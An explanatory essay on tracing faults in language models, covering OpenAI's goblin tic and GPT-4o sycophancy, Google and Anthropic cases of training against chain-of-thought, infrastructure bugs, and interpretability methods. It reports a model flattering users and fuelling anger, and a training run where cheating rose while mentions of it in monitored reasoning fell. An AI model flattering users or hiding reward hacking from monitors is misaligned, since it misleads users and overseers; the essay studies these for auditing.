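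In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't look alarming at the time. The timing doesn't explain the increase, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

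With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. By these figures, goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The setting used a system prompt, which is a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. This prompt instructed the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

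OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But a fashion among people who write in a nerdy style would also appear mainly under a nerdy prompt, and users who pick that setting may ask about fantasy games more often. The concentration is only a correlation, but it is strong enough to show where to look next.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI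 could test this without retraining by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't report trying that. This step still comes closest to identifying a cause within the Nerdy setting, because a reward that gives higher scores to answers with goblins should produce more goblins, whatever raised those scores.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not by itself explain the third of the mentions that appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they were much rarer without it. Shared parameters would produce this pattern, but so would another reward or dataset that raised both rates in the same run. Training again without the Nerdy reward would separate the two explanations. OpenAI reports no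 such run and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a high-scoring answer that mentions a goblin may be used to train a later model. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Either the reward or the SFT data may then be enough to sustain the habit, so removing only one might change little.

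After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. That is good evidence that the prompt brought the habit out, but it doesn't show how the model learned the habit. GPT-5.5, whose training started before OpenAI found the cause, never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits OpenAI's account, since a habit stored in shared parameters or copied through SFT data could appear without the prompt. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test.

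OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Testing a model trained after both changes could show whether the repair works, but not which change mattered, and OpenAI's account includes no results from such a model. The account also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case the reward may have amplified it without starting it.

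### Several changes in one update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which gave more balanced answers. The difference between the two versions is strong evidence that the update caused the fault, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible.

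The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward prefers a frank answer to a flattering one by 1 point, some newer signals prefer the flattering answer by 2 points, and training uses a weighted average in which the newer signals have weight $w$. The frank answer then leads by

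$$(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$$

A change that gives the newer signals a weight of 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4. Two such changes together bring the weight to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Each change passes its test alone, and removing either one from the combined update would fix the fault. A leave-one-out test would therefore attribute the whole fault to each change. If the fault were overdetermined, meaning that either change alone was enough to cause it, the test would attribute it to neither.

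OpenAI doesn't report training a version with one change left out, so its account doesn't show how much each change contributed. Its explanation also changed. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, its longer account attributed the problem to several changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

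Flattery is also harder to count than mentions of goblins, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, but it judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it later suspected of causing the problem. A model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

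### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Counting words can mislead an auditor even when the words are distinctive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for cheating accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it is evidence of what such a mistake can do but doesn't explain a fault in a product.

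Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent. The share of cheats that happened silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of cheats also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An auditor who counted only the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In OpenAI's case, the fault was the word "goblin" itself, so counting it could hardly mislead an auditor in this way.

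Google also did a similar run with the model's reasoning hidden from the scoring, and in that run the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is better causal evidence than anything in OpenAI's two accounts, because it compares training with and without the suspected cause. It supports the claim that the penalty made the model mention cheating less. The rise in cheating itself may have had another cause, since models can learn to exploit a flawed reward without any penalty on their reasoning.

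Similar mistakes have reached models in public use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* uses Anthropic's disclosures to describe a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) to the reward. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It went unnoticed for a long time, although Anthropic had full access to its training. An auditor of these models knows the mistake and has to look for its effects, which may include cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, based on Google's small run.

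### Faults outside the parameters

In August 2025 some people who asked Claude a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. An auditor who knows that one network handles all these languages might well suspect the multilingual training data. But the learned parameters were not at fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces a month of poor answers to three faults in the systems that run the model:

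- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing, that rose to 16 percent in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which produced the foreign characters and obvious syntax errors in code.
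- In late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration.

The compiler bug was hard to find even though it was in ordinary software. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

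Anthropic could test its explanations more directly than OpenAI could, because undoing a configuration change doesn't require retraining. It reversed the changes behind the second and third faults and corrected the routing. But it couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so it isn't known whether that model had the bug.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The company's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also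 limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the failures harder to reproduce.

Comparing platforms is a useful check before searching the training data. Claude also runs on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which the second and third faults didn't affect. When the same model fails on one platform and works on another, the parameters alone can't explain the failure. An outsider can make this comparison by sending the same prompts to both platforms, although an intermittent fault may take many prompts to show up.

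### What an outsider could have found

OpenAI's investigation started with a word that a program can count reliably. Most faults have to be identified by a judge, often another model, that can make mistakes. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes running automated raters on Gemini's answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and warns that many of the flagged answers were probably false alarms. OpenAI also had several kinds of records that outsiders lack.

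| What OpenAI examined | What it found | What an outsider could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses, split by personality | Two-thirds of goblin mentions came from Nerdy | Ask the same questions under each personality |
| Training outputs and their reward scores | The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Nothing comparable |
| Mention rates during training | Similar growth with and without the Nerdy prompt | Compare the released versions |
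| GPT-5.5's SFT data | Many examples with creature words | Nothing comparable |

Users noticed the creatures without any of these records. With enough test questions, an outside auditor could also have shown that the Nerdy setting made them more common and that they were increasing from one version to the next under the default setting. The second result would have ruled out the Nerdy prompt as the whole explanation, but the auditor could not have determined whether the rest came from pretraining text, SFT examples or rewards.

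Outsiders got one clue shortly before OpenAI explained the habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the published system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex twice instructed the model not to mention goblins, gremlins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction showed that OpenAI knew about the habit, but it didn't show where the habit came from. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Anyone could then measure how much the ban suppresses, but not see how training had produced the habit.

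The GPT-4o update would have been harder to study from outside, because the faulty version was in general use for only a few days. Someone who had saved answers from before and after the update could have shown that it changed the model's behaviour, but no outsider could run new tests on the faulty version once OpenAI had restored the old one.

### How far case reports can be trusted

None of these accounts reports how many faults the company investigated but couldn't explain, so they can't show how often tracing succeeds. Companies have more reason to write about a fault once they have explained and fixed it, and a harmless fault, such as a model repeatedly mentioning goblins, is easier to publish than one that hurt someone. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's inherited traits is one exception, as it left one of its three traits unexplained. Even so, the published cases probably make tracing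 look easier than it usually is.

Most of the evidence is also available only to the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 76.2 percent figure, see how the company chose the datasets, or look for another reward that favoured the same words. Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and outsiders have to take that largely on trust. The accounts may still be accurate, and both companies describe their own mistakes in some detail. But a company that stops at the first convincing cause may publish an incomplete explanation in good faith, as OpenAI seems to have done in its first statement about GPT-4o.

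Retraining could settle some of these doubts, but among the faults that came from training, Google's small run is the only case with a reported comparison. It would be very expensive to repeat all of a production model's training to confirm a cause that the company has already decided to remove. A partial repeat might be affordable. For example, OpenAI could start from a copy of the model saved just before personality training, run that stage with and without the Nerdy reward, and count mentions of goblins in ordinary answers.

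## Studies of what single neurons and features do

A company that has found the reward or dataset behind a fault still doesn't know which part of the finished network produces it. Researchers looking for that part usually start by asking what each component responds to. For years, most of the evidence suggested that neurons don't each do one recognisable job. If they did, an auditor could work out what went wrong from the neurons that were active during an error. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had misread much of that evidence.

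### Neurons with several jobs

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

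Neurons in language models looked at least as hard to interpret. One neuron in a small model was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that the arithmetic in each neuron is simple, but nobody knows why the combined arithmetic produces the behaviour people see, which makes failures hard to diagnose and fix.

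*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, which was the leading explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. The simplest other reason is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons store two features at right angles to each other, but turned 45 degrees away from the neurons. Either feature, at strength 1, then changes each neuron's activity by 0.71 in one direction or the other. Both neurons look polysemantic, although the features don't overlap and a rotation would separate them. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

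### How a sparse autoencoder works

In either case, the remedy seemed to be to look for the right directions rather than interpret single neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to represent the activations of one layer of the first. Training it takes four steps.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activity for each token as a list of numbers, $a$. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
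2. An encoder turns this into a much longer list of feature strengths, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}a + b_{e})$.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from those strengths, $\hat a = W_{d}f + b_{d}$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small:

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second term without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few strongest features for each token.

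The autoencoder produces a short list of active features for each token, with a strength for each. Researchers, or a language model they use, then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label the feature. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* presented a chat interface built on such an autoencoder, so that users could explore what the method can and can't do.

The penalty distorts the list slightly. If a single feature is present with strength $s$ and everything else is right, $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every strength and leaves features weaker than $\lambda/2$ off the list.

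A larger problem is the part of the activity that the decoder fails to rebuild, $a - \hat a$. Researchers can measure how much it matters by replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ while the model runs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though he thought it was hard to convert the drop in performance into computing well. Autoencoders may have improved since, but no feature label describes whatever they still fail to rebuild, so an error that arises there won't show up in the list.

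An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activity perfectly and still identify the wrong features. In the earlier example of five features spaced around a circle, two features 144 degrees apart together produce exactly the same activity as the feature between them at strength 0.62. No method that uses only this layer's activity can distinguish the two cases. When the two features are present, an autoencoder trained to use few features would tend to identify the one between them instead, even though it is absent.

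### Cammarata's challenge

Cammarata helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026 he argued that the examples were errors. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview he gave MIT Technology Review, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature that nobody had recognised.

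Another well-known case was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also never saw another such circuit and doesn't know of any other published example.

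Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. Since the number of neurons hadn't changed, a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

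The figures for language models are less firm. A neuron's activity in these models can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, calling it a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He stresses that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. For example, one neuron is strongly active for the Titanic and weakly active for other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity turned out to predict that the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only earlier words.

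Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons developed their multiple functions one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this recursive generalisation. If he is right, two functions that look unrelated in a finished network may be connected by its training history, and an auditor would need many saved states from training to see how. The four that Ai2 released for Tülu 3 would probably be too few.

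The essay divided researchers. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered it little more than a hunch and thought the hard problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

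Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent seem incompatible, possibly because they measure different things. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, has 458,752 neurons. To explain a particular answer, an auditor with correct labels for nearly all of them would still have to work out how they combine to produce it.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Potts's complaint carries less weight since November, when Goodfire published the measurements behind some of these claims. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron takes the numbers $x$ that arrive from earlier layers and computes

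$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are learned lists of numbers and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. It then adds $h\,w$, a multiple of one fixed direction $w$, to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and write to.

The researchers tested whether these neurons are sparse, describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Different neurons are weakest on different tokens, so this result doesn't mean that 92 percent of the neurons are useless.

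Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping cases that worked similarly into "modes." Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect on the output far outweighed the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode. Labeling that neuron only "Colorado" would be accurate nearly all the time, but would miss the cases where an odd error about tornadoes might arise.

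For the third property, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated activity, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

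Even with 95 percent accuracy, a search for passages that make a neuron fire could return mostly false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. Random text is also an easy comparison. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but argues that such results depend on the prompts researchers examine, whereas interpretability was originally meant to explain behaviour that nobody foresaw. A description based on ordinary text may leave out what a neuron does on the unusual prompt that exposes a fault.

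The sparsity figures above all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counting how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern less strongly. An auditor therefore has more neurons to examine in the larger models, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

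inneratom-ai also found that the router may take some of the credit. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

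Other work still finds that polysemantic neurons are widespread. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several types of language model and found that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept also responded to others. Each concept tended to produce its own range of activity, with little overlap between ranges. These results may be compatible. Goodfire finds that most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activity, roughly the top and bottom 3 percent, so a neuron could have one clear function at the extremes and several others in the middle range. Whether it can be treated as having a single function then depends on how much the middle range matters. The 2.9 percent rise in loss suggests that it matters little on average, but an average may not reflect the rare errors that an auditor is usually looking for.

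### What a neuron adds to the output

All these studies rely to some extent on what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at what a neuron contributes. They worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program and used open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because each neuron can only add more or less of one fixed direction, they could translate that direction into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal activity, illustrates the tool with a question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has. Before the model answers, the lens's top entry is "spiders".

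Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

One of their examples is a neuron that can look polysemantic but is easy to interpret from its output. The neuron, in layer 28 of the Llama model, adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who listed only its inputs would probably call it polysemantic, because computer security and the New Testament have little to do with each other. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

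Features can interfere elsewhere in a model even when its neurons are readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features into overlapping directions (superposition) in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the stream needs the compression much more. The sizes in Llama-3.1-8B make the second reason plausible. Its 458,752 neurons all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, which has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. There are 112 neurons for each of these directions, so many of their outputs have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, an auditor could read every neuron correctly and still miss an error that arises when several outputs mix in the stream.

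### Readable neurons are still shared

If Cammarata and the others are right about nearly every neuron, audits would become easier, because an auditor could study the network directly instead of training an autoencoder first and worrying about what it left out. But the "John" neuron would still be one set of parameters used to answer questions about both software and scripture. If training on security documents changed how strongly it fires or what it adds, answers about the Gospels could change too. An auditor could use the neuron's label to work out what went wrong in such an answer, but the label would not show which documents had changed the neuron or give the auditor a reason to check the security documents.

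Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed but readable. For tracing an error, "distributed" matters as much as "readable". If 20 readable neurons each add 0.5 to the score of a wrong answer, and that answer ends up 4 points ahead of the right one, switching off any one neuron still leaves the wrong answer ahead by 3.5. The auditor has to switch off nine before the model answers correctly. Any of the 167,960 possible sets of nine would work equally well, so no single neuron is the cause of the error. Each of the nine probably also helps with other questions about the same people or places.

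Finding the neuron behind a fault doesn't settle which stage of training caused the fault either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in several models that researchers had deliberately given faults, including emergent misalignment and traits acquired through subliminal learning. Fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had from pretraining. A neuron may therefore have learned its function in pretraining but begun contributing to the fault only after fine-tuning. An auditor who found that neuron could identify the component well but would still have two candidates for the training signal responsible.

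### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

All of this assumes that the descriptions are true of the network. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified regions of its brain as responding to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 200 unrelated quantities at the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten will pass by chance.

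*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead-salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model. The study gave BERT random parameters, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for internal activity that tracked whether a review was positive. It found plenty, although the network had never been trained. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Other researchers have found circuits, causal explanations and apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in untrained networks.

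Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe is a harder case because its success is real. A random network turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "wonderful" and which with "dreadful". The information about sentiment comes from the input and the probe's training, and the network only passes the words along. An auditor using a probe to look for deception, for example, could likewise find the information in a model's activity and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

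The paper's main remedy is to run the same analysis on a comparison network where the finding should disappear. It suggests several such networks, each of which rules out a different explanation for the finding.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All parameters random | Whether the finding depends on training at all |
| One block of layers random | Whether it depends on what that block learned |
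| A layer's activity rotated at random | Whether neurons are better units than any other directions |
| A partly trained version | Whether it depends on later training |

Comparing probe results with those from a random network removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The third comparison matters to the 2026 dispute because rotation keeps all the information in a layer but mixes its neurons together. If short descriptions worked just as well for rotated directions, they would not be evidence that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline. Cammarata's percentages depend more on judgement about what counts as one job, and a judge willing to see one job in a neuron might also see one in a random direction.

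*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons a low bar, since several incompatible explanations can still pass. It therefore also asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its mistakes. They should then report how uncertain the result is. "This neuron means Colorado" is hard to test in that way, but a researcher could instead predict that switching off the neuron will stop the error on at least 80 percent of similar prompts, which an experiment could show to be false.

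## Experiments that switch off or edit internal components

A label on a neuron or feature is a guess about what it does. Researchers can test the guess by changing the component while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. The result depends on how they change the component and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Many of these experiments use sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Much of the computation happens in attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to the current position.

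Ablation means switching a component off. To ablate one head, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the prompt and record how far the score for "Mary" is ahead of the score for "John". Suppose the lead is 3 points.
2. Run the prompt again, but replace the head's output with zeros. Later layers compute their results from the altered activity.
3. Compare the leads. If the lead falls to 1, the head was worth 2 points on this prompt.

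Replacing a head's output with zeros can be misleading. If the head adds roughly the same numbers on every prompt, later layers may rely on them, so removing them can do damage unrelated to John and Mary. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output over many prompts.

Activation patching instead replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run. That run uses a second prompt that is nearly identical to the first but has a different answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "John".

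1. Run the first prompt and save the activity of every component. "Mary" leads by 3.
2. Run the second prompt. "Mary" now trails by 3.
3. Run the second prompt again, overwriting one head's output with its saved output from the first prompt.
4. Measure the lead again. If "Mary" now trails by only 1.5, the patch has closed a quarter of the gap:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{second}}{\text{first} - \text{second}} = \frac{-1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.25$$

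A head that only tracks grammar behaves the same on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. This makes patching more specific than ablation, but the result depends on the second prompt.

The direction of the patch also matters when two heads work together. Suppose the behaviour appears on the first prompt but not on the second.

| How the heads combine | Disabling one head in the first run | Copying one head into the second run |
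|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No effect | Produces the behaviour |
| Both heads are needed | Removes the behaviour | No effect |

An auditor who tests in only one direction can therefore miss both heads.

### From single effects to a graph

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing which other components it acts through. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace effects from the words of a prompt to the answer. The methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes running a "replacement model" in which more interpretable features take the place of neurons. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the neurons add to the running total rather than only rebuilding one layer's activity.

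For a given prompt, the method holds fixed where each attention head looks and how the model rescales its activity. The effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the later one. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant. Extra nodes in the graph stand for whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. The researchers remove features with little influence on the answer, then change some of the remaining ones in the original model to check whether the graph is right.

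In one of Anthropic's examples, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which help activate features that promote "Austin". If "Dallas" supplied 80 percent of a Texas feature's input, and that feature supplied half of an "Austin" feature's input, then 40 percent of the "Austin" feature's input would come from "Dallas" through the Texas feature. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

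Anthropic (2025) released software for making such graphs of open models, and says the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers judged this themselves, and the prompts were not a random sample of errors. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. This is a serious limitation for the John and Mary sentence, where most of the task is choosing which name to attend to.

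Labels can also mislead readers of a graph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two similarly labelled features that are active on "green" when a model is asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting only one of them changes the answer, to "Red". The other feeds features for colour codes in software, and inhibiting it changed the answer when the question asked for green's hex value.

The team then tested whether information about what a feature feeds into helps predict its effect. Opus 4.7 ranked the features within ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of what activates each feature. It scored 0.355 when it also saw each feature's direct effects on output words and its later connections. Most of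 the improvement came from the connections, but it was modest, so an auditor still has to run the intervention to determine a feature's effect.

### Components that serve several tasks

The best-known early evidence that tasks share components comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Jack Merullo and colleagues. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of items, such as an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and has to give the colour of one. In GPT2-Medium, about 78 percent of the attention heads in one task's circuit were also in the other's.

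Comparing the Colored Objects circuit with the IOI circuit helped to explain why GPT2-Medium answered only about half of the Colored Objects questions correctly. This was partly because heads that suppress the wrong name in IOI did little to suppress the wrong colours. Adjusting four heads to make the circuit work more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 percent.

Two similar tasks in one model can't show how common such sharing is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a study that found the IOI circuit again under altered prompts, but with extra connections. It also reports a test that selected heads using a symbolic version of a task, then intervened on them in a version written in ordinary language. The heads still had an effect, which supports partial reuse. But both versions required a yes or no answer, so the heads may have been shared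 because they help produce that answer rather than weigh the evidence. The paper advises against assuming either that components are reused in a new setting or that they aren't.

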